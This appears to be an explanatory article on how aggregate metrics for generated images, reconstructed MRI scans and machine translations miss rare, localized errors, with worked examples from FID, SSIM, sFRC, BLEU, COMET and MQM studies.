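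In tests on eight kinds of difference, ZID detected each one in at least 70 percent of trials, which none of the 12 other methods did. But when Chen removed two of ten classes from a set of images, FID detected the loss in 93 percent of trials and ZID in 85 percent. Chen set the strength of each difference so that at least one method would do well. This makes the comparison fair, but the tests don't show how rare a fault ZID can detect. ZID also cannot identify the faulty images, because its outputs all describe the set as a whole.

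### Comparing each image with its nearest neighbors

Precision and recall for image sets come closer to measuring individual images. To compute precision, a program draws a ball around the embedding of each real image, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbor among the real images. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the generated images. Low precision suggests unrealistic images, and low recall suggests missing variety.

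Each generated image therefore gets a yes or no before any averaging. If a fault pushes images outside every ball, precision falls in proportion to how common the fault is, and a developer can list the rejected images. However, the balls can be far too large.

Vashist and colleagues illustrate this with two small sets of points. The real set consists of the five corners of a regular pentagon, each at distance 1 from the center. The generated set has one point at the center and five at the corners of a pentagon that is about 12 percent larger and turned by 36 degrees. The two sets share no points. With k = 1, the ball around each real point has a radius of 1.18. The central point is 1 away from each real point, and each outer corner is 0.66 from the nearest one, so all six generated points count as realistic. Precision and recall are both perfect. The researchers chose the size of the larger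 pentagon so that the means and covariances of the two sets match, which makes the Fréchet distance 0.

They found the same problem with real photographs. They encoded 5,000 of them, added noise to the codes and decoded the results, which left visible distortions. Precision was 1.00 at all six noise levels, and recall did not change either. Precision was less able to detect distortions here than in an ordinary evaluation, because the reference set contained the clean original of every distorted photograph, so each one had a close neighbor. Precision also depends heavily on the choice of k. For one generator, it rose from 0.52 to 0.78 when k went from 1 to 3, and to 0.99 at k = 50, on the same images.

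Vashist and colleagues instead propose Chamfer distance, which measures how far apart the images are without using balls. Chamfer-Fidelity is the average distance from each generated image to its nearest real one, and Chamfer-Coverage is the average distance from each real image to its nearest generated one. For the pentagons, these are 0.72 and 0.66. In the noise test, Chamfer-Fidelity rose at every noise level, from 31.38 to 34.96.

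The metric also separated two generators that the FID did not. StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, and DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model, had FIDs of 2.09 and 1.92, but their Chamfer-Fidelity values, computed with DINOv2 embeddings, were 76.17 and 58.00. Chamfer-Fidelity averages distances, not squared distances, so a rare fault changes it in proportion to the fault's prevalence. If 1 percent of DiT-XL/2's images moved as far from the photographs as StyleGAN-XL's are on average, its score would rise by about 0.18. This rise would be detectable because the score varied by only about 0.02 between repeated samples.

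A developer can also sort the images by Chamfer distance and inspect those with the largest distances. In the paper's examples, the closest images are clean and well formed, and the farthest have cluttered compositions. A large distance may therefore mean that a picture is unusual rather than faulty. Because each picture is represented by one embedding of the whole, the distance does not show where a fault is, and a portrait with a sixth finger may still be very close to a real portrait.

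### Histograms of image tokens

Jia and colleagues instead represented each picture using a tokenizer, a network that compresses an image into a short sequence of codes, called tokens, from which a second network can rebuild it. Their tokenizer turns each picture into 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096. The tokens have to keep texture and sharpness, which a recognition network learns to ignore, because rebuilding the picture requires them.

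Codebook Histogram Distance (CHD) compares how often each token occurs in the real and generated sets. Its first half is

CHD-1D = (1/√2) √(Σ (√h_r(v) − √h_g(v))²)

where h_r(v) and h_g(v) are the shares of all tokens that equal v in the real and generated sets, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is 0 if the two sets use every token equally often and 1 if they have no token in common. The second half does the same for pairs of adjacent tokens, and CHD is the average of the two. The pairs are meant to capture local structure. But in this kind of tokenizer, a token's position in the sequence seems to correspond to properties such as blur or lighting, so adjacent tokens need not describe adjacent parts of the picture.

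CHD agreed with human ratings somewhat better than the FID. On six generators in one collection, its rank correlation with those ratings was 0.829, against 0.771 for the FID, a difference too small to mean much with six systems. In a larger collection, with nine generators and a set of real images, the correlations were 0.867 and 0.648. CHD also stabilized with about 1,000 images, while the FID needed more than 10,000.

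The distance still describes a whole set, so a small fault barely changes it. If a generator has a CHD-1D of 0.1 and 1 percent of its images then gain one token that never occurs in real pictures, the distance rises only from 0.1000 to 0.1002, even though this is the easiest kind of fault for the metric to detect.

The same paper has a second metric for single images, the Code Mixture Model Score. Jia and colleagues damaged photographs by replacing tokens at random, swapping fragments between pictures and adding blur or other distortions. They trained a small network to predict each image's quality, defined as exp(−20p), where p is the severity of the damage. For random replacement, p is the probability of replacing each token. One replaced token in 128 lowers the target from 1 to about 0.86, so training strongly rewards detecting small faults.

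Given two images, the score picked the one people preferred 61 to 75 percent of the time, depending on the collection, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It works without human labels and can flag individual pictures for review. But the network averages over all the tokens before predicting a score, and the score doesn't show where the damage is.

### Maps trained on human marks

To locate a fault, a method has to keep information about each position in the image separate until the end. The usual approach is to train a network to mark faulty regions, using images that people have already marked. A standard dataset for this is RichHF-18K (Liang et al., 2024), for which 27 annotators labeled 18,000 generated images. Each image has a map of implausible regions, a map of regions that don't match the prompt, and four scores for overall qualities.

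*ImageDoctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a more recent model on these data. The model draws boxes around possible flaws, then writes out its reasoning about them and gives four scores. A separate decoder produces the two maps. On images where people had marked an artifact, the predicted maps had an average correlation of 0.571 with the human ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. The model from Liang's team reached 0.556 and a standard image network reached 0.506, so progress on locating artifacts has been modest. A perfect score is unrealistic because annotators also disagree about what to mark.

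The maps for mismatches with the prompt were much worse, with a correlation of 0.225. This may be partly because a missing object has no obvious location. The overall scores improved more than the maps did. Their average correlation with human scores rose from 0.586 to 0.741.

Even an imperfect map can be useful in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an image a single reward, so a bad hand also lowers the reward for the correct parts of the picture. Guo and colleagues used the maps to give each region its own reward. Their generator's score on the preference model ImageReward was 0.818 before reinforcement learning, 1.029 after training with only the overall scores, and 1.100 after training with the regional rewards. The paper also shows examples in which the regional reward removed an artifact that remained under the single reward. ImageReward gives each picture one overall score,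 so these numbers do not measure how many local faults disappeared.

### Vision-language models as inspectors

Marking tens of thousands of images is expensive, and new generators make new mistakes, so developers also use general vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures and text. *ArtifactLens* (2026) describes a system that leaves such a model unchanged and builds a procedure around it using a few hundred labeled examples for each kind of artifact. The system had the best results on five benchmarks of faulty human anatomy and also worked for misshapen objects and animals. It labels each picture "artifact" or "not artifact" but does not show where the artifact is.

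A model can give an image the correct label for the wrong reason. *SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 475 generated images that each had one conspicuous fault, 356 similar photographs, and 119 generated images without the fault. Some of the faulty images had been made by repainting a small region of these 119. For a faulty image, a model had to answer four separate multiple-choice questions: whether there was an artifact, which part of the picture it affected, which box contained it, and what was wrong. In one example, a man holding a banana had an extra finger on his left hand. Several models correctly reported an artifact, but most of them attributed it to the other hand or the banana.

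Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most sensitive of the 20 models, reported an artifact in 99.4 percent of the faulty images but answered all four questions correctly for only 53.3 percent of them. It also reported artifacts in about half of the real photographs. Other models missed faults instead. GPT-5.4, for example, never reported an artifact in a photograph but found only 4.6 percent of the real faults. Human raters made almost no errors of either kind.

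False alarms matter most when faults are rare. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 generated images have a conspicuous fault and that Gemini 3.1 Pro flags the clean ones at the same rate as it flagged the photographs. It would flag about 512 images, of which 30, or roughly one in 17, would be faulty. A person could then check only the flagged images, about half the total, and miss almost no faults, but the flags alone would not give a usable estimate of how common faults are.

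The faults in this test were also easier to detect than usual. Zhang and colleagues picked most of them from about 13,000 generated images, keeping only simple compositions with a single prominent defect. Detection rates would probably be lower for smaller or less distinct faults. However, the models date from 2025 and the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

### Counting objects

Some local faults depend on the prompt. A flawless picture of two dogs is still wrong if the user asked for three. GenEval, a benchmark that Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt published in 2023, checks for such faults by running an object detector on each generated picture and comparing the result with the prompt. The picture passes only if it contains the right objects, in the number, color or position that the prompt specified. Other tests, such as TIFA, use a model that answers questions about the picture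 instead of a detector.

These tests judge every image separately, and the detector's boxes show which objects it counted. A developer can therefore trace a failed prompt to a missing or extra object, or to a mistake by the detector. The score is the share of images that pass, so a failure that affects 1 percent of them lowers it by one percentage point. But the tests cover only what the prompt specifies and the detector recognizes. If a prompt asks for one person and the detector finds one, the image passes even if that person has eleven fingers.

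## Brain scans with blood vessels that were not there

A reconstructed medical scan can have a correct version, unlike a generated face. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider et al., 2020) describes a competition to reconstruct brain scans from incomplete data, where the organizers could compare every reconstruction with the true image. Radiologists usually preferred the reconstruction with the best score, but some high-scoring images contained a blood vessel or another structure that the patient did not have.

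### Reconstructing a scan from part of the data

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures spatial frequencies, which describe how brightness varies at coarse and fine scales, and a computer converts them into a picture with an inverse Fourier transform. The scanner collects the frequencies in lines, and its hardware limits how fast it can collect them. The main way to shorten a scan is therefore to collect fewer lines.

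If lines are missing, the inverse Fourier transform alone produces an image with blur or overlapping copies of the anatomy. Recording the same signal with several receiver coils in different positions makes up for some of the missing lines. A neural network trained on complete scans can estimate more of the missing information from what brains usually look like, but its estimate may be wrong for a particular patient and still look like ordinary anatomy.

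The fastMRI organizers, mainly from Facebook AI Research and the NYU School of Medicine, deleted lines of data from complete scans, so they had a true image for each one. They held back 894 of their 7,299 scans for the evaluation. Eight groups submitted 19 entries across three tracks. Networks in the 4X track received a quarter of the lines, and those in the 8X track an eighth. The Transfer track also used a quarter of the lines, but its scans came from GE and Philips machines, while all the training scans came from Siemens machines.

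### How SSIM compares two images

The organizers scored submissions by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which Wang, Bovik and colleagues introduced in 2004. A program places a small window at the same position in the reconstruction and the true image, and calculates

SSIM(x, y) = (2m_x m_y + C₁)(2s_xy + C₂) / ((m_x² + m_y² + C₁)(s_x² + s_y² + C₂))

Here x and y are the two windows, m_x and m_y their average brightness, s_x² and s_y² their variances, and s_xy the covariance between them. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by numbers near zero. The factors with C₁ compare brightness, and those with C₂ compare contrast and pattern. Two identical windows score 1. The program moves the window across the image and averages the scores.

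SSIM is thus an aggregate metric even for a single image, and it dilutes a localized failure as mean squared error does. Suppose a false vessel lowers the SSIM from 0.96 to 0.30 at 400 of the 102,400 window positions in a 320-by-320 image. The image's score falls by 0.0026. If the image is one of 14 slices in a scan and the others are unaffected, the scan's average falls by about 0.0002. The average over the 303 evaluation scans in the 4X track falls by less than a millionth.

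A harmless difference can lower SSIM far more than the vessel in the example if it covers a large area. The HungryGrads team set the air around the head to nearly zero, where the true images had faint noise. If that noise averages 3 percent of the maximum brightness, SSIM's brightness term falls to about 0.1 there with the usual constant. This lowered the team's SSIM by about 0.3, roughly a hundred times the drop from the vessel. When the organizers masked out the background and recalculated the scores, the team improved markedly but still missed the final. Masking would have changed the finalists only in the Transfer track.

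### Radiologists mostly preferred the highest score

A neuroradiologist chose six cases per track, with tumors, strokes and other conditions. Six radiologists then ranked the three submissions with the highest SSIM in each track by how well each showed the abnormality. They had the true image for comparison and did not know which team had made which reconstruction.

| Track | Finalist | Average SSIM | Average rank (1 is best) |
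|---|---|---|---|
| 4X | AIRS Medical | 0.964 | 1.36 |
| 4X | ATB | 0.960 | 2.22 |
| 4X | Neurospin | 0.959 | 1.94 |
| 8X | AIRS Medical | 0.952 | 1.28 |
| 8X | ATB | 0.944 | 2.28 |
| 8X | Neurospin | 0.942 | 2.25 |
| Transfer | AIRS Medical | 0.940 | 1.11 |
| Transfer | MRRecon | 0.930 | 1.97 |
| Transfer | ResoNNance | 0.913 | 2.78 |

In 16 of the 18 cases, the radiologists gave their best rating to the finalist with the highest SSIM. Chance would produce about six such matches. This is good evidence that SSIM can identify the best system, although the cases are not independent tests. AIRS Medical had the highest average SSIM in every track, so much of the agreement may reflect one team's clear lead. The radiologists also saw only finalists, so their ratings can't show whether selection by SSIM had eliminated a submission they would have liked.

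SSIM was less informative when scores were close. ATB scored 0.001 higher than Neurospin in one track and 0.002 higher in another, but the radiologists slightly preferred Neurospin in both.

To measure how far the radiologists agreed with each other, the organizers used Kendall's coefficient of concordance:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of judges and n is the number of items they rank. An item's total is the sum of its ranks, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean. If six radiologists rank three finalists identically, the totals are 6, 12 and 18, so S is 72 and W is 1. If every finalist has a total of 12, W is 0.

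The organizers' average W over the cases in each track, corrected for ties, was 0.457 for 4X, 0.386 for 8X and 0.781 for Transfer, where the teams' scores were furthest apart. Muckley and colleagues attribute the lower values mainly to the near tie between ATB and Neurospin, but that can't be the whole explanation. If all six radiologists had ranked AIRS Medical first and split evenly over the other two, the ranks would total 6, 15 and 15, and W would be 0.75. The radiologists must often have also disagreed about which reconstruction was best, or seen no difference. Several found that the 4X reconstructions showed the abnormalities about equally well.

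### False anatomy in images with high scores

The paper shows a false structure from each track. In a 4X image, Neurospin's network drew a blood vessel that did not exist, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal nearby. In an 8X image, ATB's network added a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid, and it blurred the edges of a mass. In the Transfer track, ResoNNance's network added a false structure that looked like either a sulcus (a groove in the brain's surface) or a prominent vessel.

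Muckley and colleagues report that these images had high SSIM scores. All three teams had trained their networks to maximize SSIM or a variant of it, so the networks had learned to do well on the measure later used to select them. Some networks changed an abnormality into something that looked like a normal sulcus or vessel. This may be more dangerous than an obvious defect, because it gives a radiologist no reason to look again. The organizers did not count such errors, so it is unknown how common they were in the 894 scans.

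A reconstruction can also lose a real structure. *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (Knoll, Murrell and colleagues, 2020) describes the previous year's competition, which used knee scans. A small bony outgrowth was invisible in all four top-ranked reconstructions at fourfold acceleration, and a torn meniscus disappeared at eightfold acceleration. The organizers let radiologists choose the winners because they had expected SSIM to give limited insight into diagnostic quality.

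The absolute scores were a poor guide to whether an image was good enough for diagnosis. In the 2020 competition, the 8X winner's average score of 0.952 was only 0.007 below that of the third-placed finalist in the 4X track, yet several radiologists said that none of the 8X images they saw would be acceptable.

People's overall ratings can also hide local errors. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) quote a clinical study of scans accelerated with Deep Resolve Boost. Image quality was rated as unchanged or better than in standard scans for 95.7 percent of the sequences (the separate series of images in an examination), but 84.8 percent of the accelerated sequences had new artifacts.

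### Comparing small patches by spatial frequency

When the 2020 competition ended, its organizers knew of no automated way to measure false structures. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have since developed one, called scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC). It is based on the observation that false structures usually occupy a small area and a limited range of spatial frequencies (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026, *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*).

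The program cuts the reconstruction and the true image into matching patches and takes the Fourier transform of each. It then sorts the frequencies into rings, from coarse structure to fine detail, and calculates a correlation for each ring:

FRC(r) = Σ F₁(q)F₂*(q) / √(Σ|F₁(q)|² × Σ|F₂(q)|²)

F₁ and F₂ are the transforms of the two patches, the asterisk marks the complex conjugate, and each sum covers all frequencies q in ring r. The result is 1 if the patches have the same pattern at that scale and near 0 if their patterns are unrelated. Even in a faithful reconstruction, the result normally falls toward the finest scales, where noise dominates, so the program looks for patches where it falls at coarser scales than it should.

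This requires two thresholds. In the MRI test, the program recorded the frequency at which the correlation dropped below 0.75, and flagged the patch if that frequency was 0.16 cycles per pixel or lower. At 0.16, a pattern repeats about every six pixels, or 6 millimeters in these scans, so a flag means that the two patches differ in structure of about that size or coarser.

Developers can set the frequency cutoff by taking patches that experts have identified as false, finding the frequency at which each patch's correlation drops, and putting the cutoff just above the highest of these. For MRI, the FDA team instead used one image and a map of false structures from an earlier mathematical method, and chose the settings whose flags overlapped best with the map.

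Patch size also matters. In tests on CT scans, patches of 96 by 96 pixels or larger diluted small errors, while patches of 32 by 32 or smaller caused more false alarms. The team used 64 by 64 for CT and 48 by 48 for MRI.

The MRI test covered four children's brain scans, divided into 196 patches. A U-Net, a common type of image network, was trained on adult scans and then reconstructed the children's scans from a third of the data. The program flagged 43 of the U-Net's patches, 42 from a conventional method without a neural network, and 60 from a plain inverse Fourier transform given the same third of the data. When the plain transform had nearly complete data, the program flagged only 2 patches.

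The difference in SSIM was much smaller, with the U-Net scoring only 0.025 below the reference method, which applied the plain transform to nearly complete data. A developer comparing the two scores could easily conclude that the network had almost matched a full scan, but sFRC flagged 22 percent of the network's patches and 1 percent of the reference method's.

The 1 percent is the closest the study comes to a false-alarm rate, since those scans should contain little to find. The researchers and a medical officer examined the flagged patches in the test images and found some abnormality in the vast majority. But they did not label every patch, so the study doesn't establish what share of false structures sFRC finds or how often it flags faithful patches in a network's output. sFRC missed some errors, including distorted sulci in the U-Net's output.

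A flag can also mark lost detail rather than invented anatomy, so someone still has to look at each flagged patch. The plain transform had the most flags on a third of the data, although it has no learned knowledge of brains that could lead it to invent a vessel. In the CT test, which restored images after a fourfold reduction in resolution, sFRC flagged 37 percent of patches from ordinary interpolation, which mainly blurs, and about 4 percent from a GAN.

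Some of the CT errors could have affected a diagnosis. A GAN turned one continuous loop of bowel into two. Elsewhere it gave fat the brightness of air, and radiologists look for even small amounts of air where there should be none.

A second GAN had a higher SSIM than the first on the same CT images (0.970 against 0.945), but more of its patches were flagged (502 against 451 out of 12,032). Kc and colleagues acknowledge that the extra flags may be false alarms. But the result is consistent with the finding in *CHEM* that models with similar accuracy can differ in how much they hallucinate. In that paper, Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025) developed a different measure of false detail and tested it on astronomical and everyday images.

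The FDA team also tried SSIM and the FID on small patches with and without false structures, and found no consistent pattern that separated the two groups, so using small patches was not enough by itself.

### Testing the metrics on planted errors

Testing SSIM directly requires many images in which the false structures are already known. Experts can't easily identify these structures. In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) asked two specialists to mark false patches in 50 images, and the specialists' chance-corrected agreement was only 0.30, where 1 is perfect. The team therefore added false structures to images deliberately.

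The researchers degraded 1,450 brain images to resemble scans from a cheaper, weaker scanner, then used a diffusion model to restore each one. Normally, this method adjusts the picture at every denoising step to agree better with the degraded input. HalluGen reverses that adjustment in one to three small patches, so the model fills them with plausible content that contradicts the input.

For another set of images, HalluGen keeps the agreement with the input but pushes the chosen patches away from the true image, so the planted structure fits the measurements but is wrong. The dataset contains an ordinary restoration and one of each kind of error for every image, for a total of 4,350 pictures. Two experts who tried to distinguish planted errors from ordinary restorations were right 50.5 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

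The team measured detection by AUC, the probability that a metric gives a worse score to a random image with an error than to a random one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They also tested the metrics on 300 outputs of three existing restoration networks. People had labeled each output as containing false structures or not.

| Metric | Errors that contradict the input | Errors that fit the input | Real network outputs |
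|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Multi-scale SSIM | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| SHAFE with ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| SHAFE with DINOv3 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Plain SSIM was close to guessing on two of the three tests and worse than guessing on errors that fit the input. Multi-scale SSIM, which repeats the comparison at several resolutions, did much better than plain SSIM on errors that contradict the input. On errors that fit the input, its AUC was 0.21, so the image with the false structure usually got the better score. This is possibly because the planted patches matched the degraded input more closely than the ordinary restorations did, which could raise their scores at coarse resolutions.

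The AUCs for multi-scale SSIM need some caution because they don't match its effect sizes as closely as those of the other metrics do. Kim and colleagues define effect size as the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. For the other metrics, the AUC is close to what the effect size implies if the scores follow bell curves. For multi-scale SSIM, the effect sizes of 0.69 and 0.16 imply an AUC of about 0.69 for errors that contradict the input and either 0.46 or 0.54 for errors that fit it. Its advantage over plain SSIM on the first kind of error is probably real but may be smaller than the table suggests, and the reversal on the second kind may be much weaker.

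SHAFE is the team's own metric. It compares the features of matching patches and gives the worst patches more weight:

SHAFE = Σ w_i d_i, with w_i = exp(d_i/τ) / Σ exp(d_j/τ)

Here d_i is the difference between the features in patch i, and a smaller τ gives large differences more weight. Suppose one of an image's 256 patches differs by 0.5 and the others by 0.1. The ordinary average is 0.102, barely above the 0.1 it would be without the bad patch. With τ = 0.05, SHAFE is 0.47. The choice of feature network still matters, since the version with ResNet-50 had an AUC of only 0.58 on real outputs.

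### Measuring the error in a chosen region

Iagaru and colleagues take a more general approach and measure the error only in specified parts of the image. For two images x and x′ and a list of regions R, they define

‖x − x′‖ = (Σ_R ‖x − x′‖_{q,R}^p)^(1/p)

The inner term is an ordinary error norm for one region. It raises the absolute difference at each pixel to the power q, adds up the results, and takes the q-th root. With a single region, as in the team's experiments, the formula measures only the error in that region. With several regions, a larger p gives more weight to the region with the largest error.

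Measuring the error in one region keeps it from being averaged over the whole image, but someone has to choose the region. A radiologist who already doubts that a vessel is real can draw a box around it. A developer who doesn't suspect a particular spot would have to divide the whole image into regions and measure each one, and a large error in one of them could still be a harmless change in brightness.

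The same paper explains why better training cannot remove every false detail. Suppose two realistic brain images, x and x′, would produce the same incomplete data, to within the noise. A network that receives these data and returns an image z cannot be close to both, because the triangle inequality gives

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − z‖ + ‖z − x′‖

At least one of the two errors must be at least half the distance between x and x′. If the two images differ by one vessel, the data don't show whether the patient has it, and a network that always draws it will be wrong for some patients.

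Iagaru and colleagues prove a stronger version of this. If two sufficiently different realistic images both agree with the data, and a method returns one of them, then there is a possible patient for whom the method's output contains a false detail. The proof concerns the worst case and gives no estimate of how often this happens. The remedy is to reduce the ambiguity, for example by collecting more lines.

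They also prove that if a reconstruction agrees with the data to within the noise, any false detail in it can change the data by at most twice the noise limit. Checking the picture against the lines the scanner collected will therefore not reveal the error. In HalluGen, plain and multi-scale SSIM did worst on this kind of error.

### Patients have no true image to compare with

SSIM, sFRC, SHAFE and the regional error all require the true image. Developers have it in tests because they start with a complete scan and delete lines from it. When a hospital accelerates a real scan, the machine never collects those lines, so there is no true image for comparison. These methods can estimate how often a network makes errors on test scans, but they cannot check a particular patient's scan.

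Kim and colleagues trained a detector to predict whether a restored image contains a false structure, using only the restoration and the degraded input. Like artifact maps for generated pictures, it doesn't need the true image. Its AUC was 0.91 for planted errors that contradict the input, 0.77 for planted errors consistent with the input, and 0.73 for real network outputs. The detector did better than SSIM, which was given the true image, but it is far from reliable enough to rule out false structures in an individual scan.

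Iagaru and colleagues propose two other checks. In one, a program searches a collection of images for two different ones that both fit the patient's data, which would show that the data are ambiguous. But the fastMRI collection rarely contains even one image that fits a new scan.

In the other check, a radiologist replaces a doubtful detail with something plausible, such as ordinary tissue in place of a vessel. A program then keeps only the part of the change that would leave the measured data the same. If the edited picture still looks realistic, the data are not enough to determine whether the vessel exists. The check works only if the radiologist already suspects the right detail, and the program needs a linear model of how the scanner produces its data.

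Another scan of the same patient can sometimes show whether an apparent abnormality is real. In two patients from the Deep Resolve Boost study, the accelerated images had new artifacts in the temporal lobes that could have been mistaken for disease. Other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, showed no lesions there.

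## Translations with one serious error

Most sentences have many correct translations, whereas a reconstructed scan has one true image to match. Older automatic metrics compare a translation with a single reference written by a professional translator, so a translation that reverses a medical instruction can score well while a correct one in different words scores zero. Newer metrics handle different wording better, but they are more reliable for ranking translation systems than for judging a single translation. The main alternative is to mark each error and its severity. Language models can now do this about as well as professional linguists for some languages, although those linguists often disagree with each other.

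### How BLEU scores a missing "not"

BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, measures how many of a translation's words and short phrases also occur in a reference translation. Suppose the reference is "The patient should not take the tablets with milk." One system produces the same sentence without "not." Another produces "The patient must not take the pills with milk," which is correct. BLEU scores the first translation higher because more of its words and phrases match the reference.

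For each translation, a program lists every sequence of one, two, three and four consecutive words. It then calculates what share of the sequences of each length also occurs in the reference, and combines the four shares:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ to p₄ are the shares for the four lengths, and B is a penalty for short translations. B equals 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise exp(1 − r/c), where r is the number of words in the reference and c is the number in the translation. The two translations score as follows, not counting full stops.

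| | "Not" is missing | Correct, in other words |
|---|---|---|
| Single words found in the reference | 8 of 8 | 7 of 9 |
| Two-word sequences | 6 of 7 | 4 of 8 |
| Three-word sequences | 4 of 6 | 1 of 7 |
| Four-word sequences | 2 of 5 | 0 of 6 |
| Length penalty B | 0.88 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.61 | 0 |

Deleting "not" affects only the sequences that run across the gap. The correct translation replaces two words, and every four-word sequence contains at least one of them, so p₄ is 0, which makes the whole product 0. Many programs avoid this by smoothing, for example by counting half a match where there is none. That raises the correct translation's score to 0.26, still less than half the score of the dangerous translation.

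Researchers usually report BLEU for a whole test set, on a scale from 0 to 100. The program adds up the matches from all the sentences before it calculates the shares, so one sentence can no longer make the product zero. But this pooling dilutes serious errors. If a test set has 1,000 sentences like this one, and 999 translations match their references exactly while one lacks its "not," BLEU falls from 100 to 99.97.

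That drop is far too small to notice. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) estimates that two systems must differ by 3.0 BLEU points for there to be an 80 percent chance that human ratings also favor the higher-scoring one by a significant margin. In the example, nearly 90 of the 1,000 translations would have to lose their "not" to lower the score by that much.

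### Metrics that learn from human ratings

BERTScore handles synonyms by comparing embeddings instead of the words themselves. It pairs each word of the translation with the most similar word in the reference, so "pills" gets nearly full credit for "tablets." It is less helpful for detecting the missing "not," because eight of the nine words in the reference still have an exact match in the translation.

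The 2022 version of COMET computes embeddings of the source sentence, the translation and the reference, and a network trained on human ratings predicts a score from them. Such a network can learn that people penalize a reversed meaning more than an unusual word. A related metric, COMETKiwi, works without a reference, so it can score translations of text that has no existing translation. Google's more recent MetricX-25 adapts a language model, Gemma 3, to score translations, and other evaluators instruct a general model to rate them.

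Lavie and colleagues compared these approaches for WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which runs competitions for translation systems and for the metrics used to score them. They measured how well each metric matched human judgments of which of two systems was better and which of two translations of the same text was better. The table gives averages over 14 language pairs, where 1 is perfect agreement.

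| Metric | Comparing systems | Comparing single translations |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| chrF (matches sequences of characters) | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| GPT-4.1 as a grader | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 as a grader | 0.833 | 0.352 |

The language models were the best at ranking systems but did worse than BLEU on individual translations. An evaluator can therefore identify the best system and still often misjudge the translation a patient will read.

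COMET did poorly on systems partly because some developers had tuned their translation systems to score well on COMET or similar metrics, which made those scores less informative. When the organizers left out the systems likely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22 rose to 0.770, level with BLEU. The organizers could not fully explain why the older metrics did so well in 2025 after losing to learned metrics in earlier years. The 2025 texts were harder and longer than before, and they covered more languages.

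The organizers also tested whether metrics could detect catastrophic translations, which they defined as those that a human annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. They measured this by F1, which combines two shares:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged translations that are catastrophic, and recall, the share of catastrophic translations that the metric flags. In English–Serbian, where some systems had written in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, a second human annotator reached an F1 of 86 percent, compared with 74 percent for GPT-4.1, 42 percent for COMET-22 and 18 percent for BLEU. These figures are optimistic because the organizers chose the best cutoff for each metric after seeing the human scores.

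The higher scores for Egyptian Arabic are less informative. COMET-22 had an F1 of 79 percent, but a control metric that reads the source text and not the translation had 76 percent. So many of the Arabic translations were catastrophic that a metric could score well by flagging nearly all of them. An earlier automatic screening had also found no major problem with systems that wrote in the wrong language, dialect or script.

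### Tests with planted errors

Ordinary test sets contain too few errors of any one kind to show which kinds a metric misses. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) therefore includes examples of 68 kinds of translation problem, from single-character changes to errors that take real-world knowledge to notice. Each example pairs a good translation with an incorrect one, and a metric passes if it scores the good one higher.

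The researchers ran the metrics submitted to WMT in 2022 on these examples. They recommended combining metrics with different strengths and relying more on the source text and less on word overlap with the reference. The missing "not" shows how word overlap can mislead, since the bad translation shares more phrases with the reference than the good one does.

This kind of test shows only which translation scores higher. A metric passes if it gives 0.90 to a translation with the correct dose and 0.89 to one with the wrong dose, but that difference will disappear in any average. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a stricter test. They added errors to texts and checked whether each metric's score fell by an amount that matched the damage. BERTScore gave misleading results when they cut off the ends of summaries.

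He et al. also tested MAUVE, a distributional metric for text that is roughly analogous to the FID for images. MAUVE represents each text by an embedding from the language model GPT-2, sorts the embeddings into clusters, and compares how human and generated texts are spread over them. Its scores hardly changed when errors were at the beginning or in the middle of a text, probably because it uses the embedding at the last word, which is influenced most by the words just before it. A false statement in the opening sentence could therefore leave the score almost unchanged, no matter how many texts contained one.

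WMT still invites researchers to submit tests with planted errors. In 2025, these tests showed that metrics could give good scores to fluent text unrelated to the source. They also showed gender bias, unstable scores for very poor translations, and weak agreement with human judgments in languages with little training data.

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, used GPT-4.1 mini to check ordinary translations for accuracy and fluency, and then to read each whole document and check whether it referred to the same person, place or term consistently. The consistency check changed the scores of 2,726 of 26,885 items (10.1 percent), but no two systems swapped places in the overall ranking. The team had no human annotations, so some of the inconsistencies may be false alarms, and the model seemed to track names unreliably in long documents.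 But even if the inconsistencies were all real, a developer who looked only at the ranking would have missed them.

### Counting errors by severity

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a form of per-instance evaluation that replaces an overall impression with a list of errors. A professional translator compares the translation with the source, marks each faulty span, and assigns it a severity and a category, such as mistranslation or punctuation.

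*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) set the weights that WMT has generally followed. A perfect translation scores 0. A minor error adds 1 point and a major error adds 5, except that a minor punctuation error adds 0.1 and a passage so bad that it no longer counts as a translation adds 25. If a translation of the tablet instruction omits the "not," has one awkward phrase and misplaces a comma, it scores 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1.

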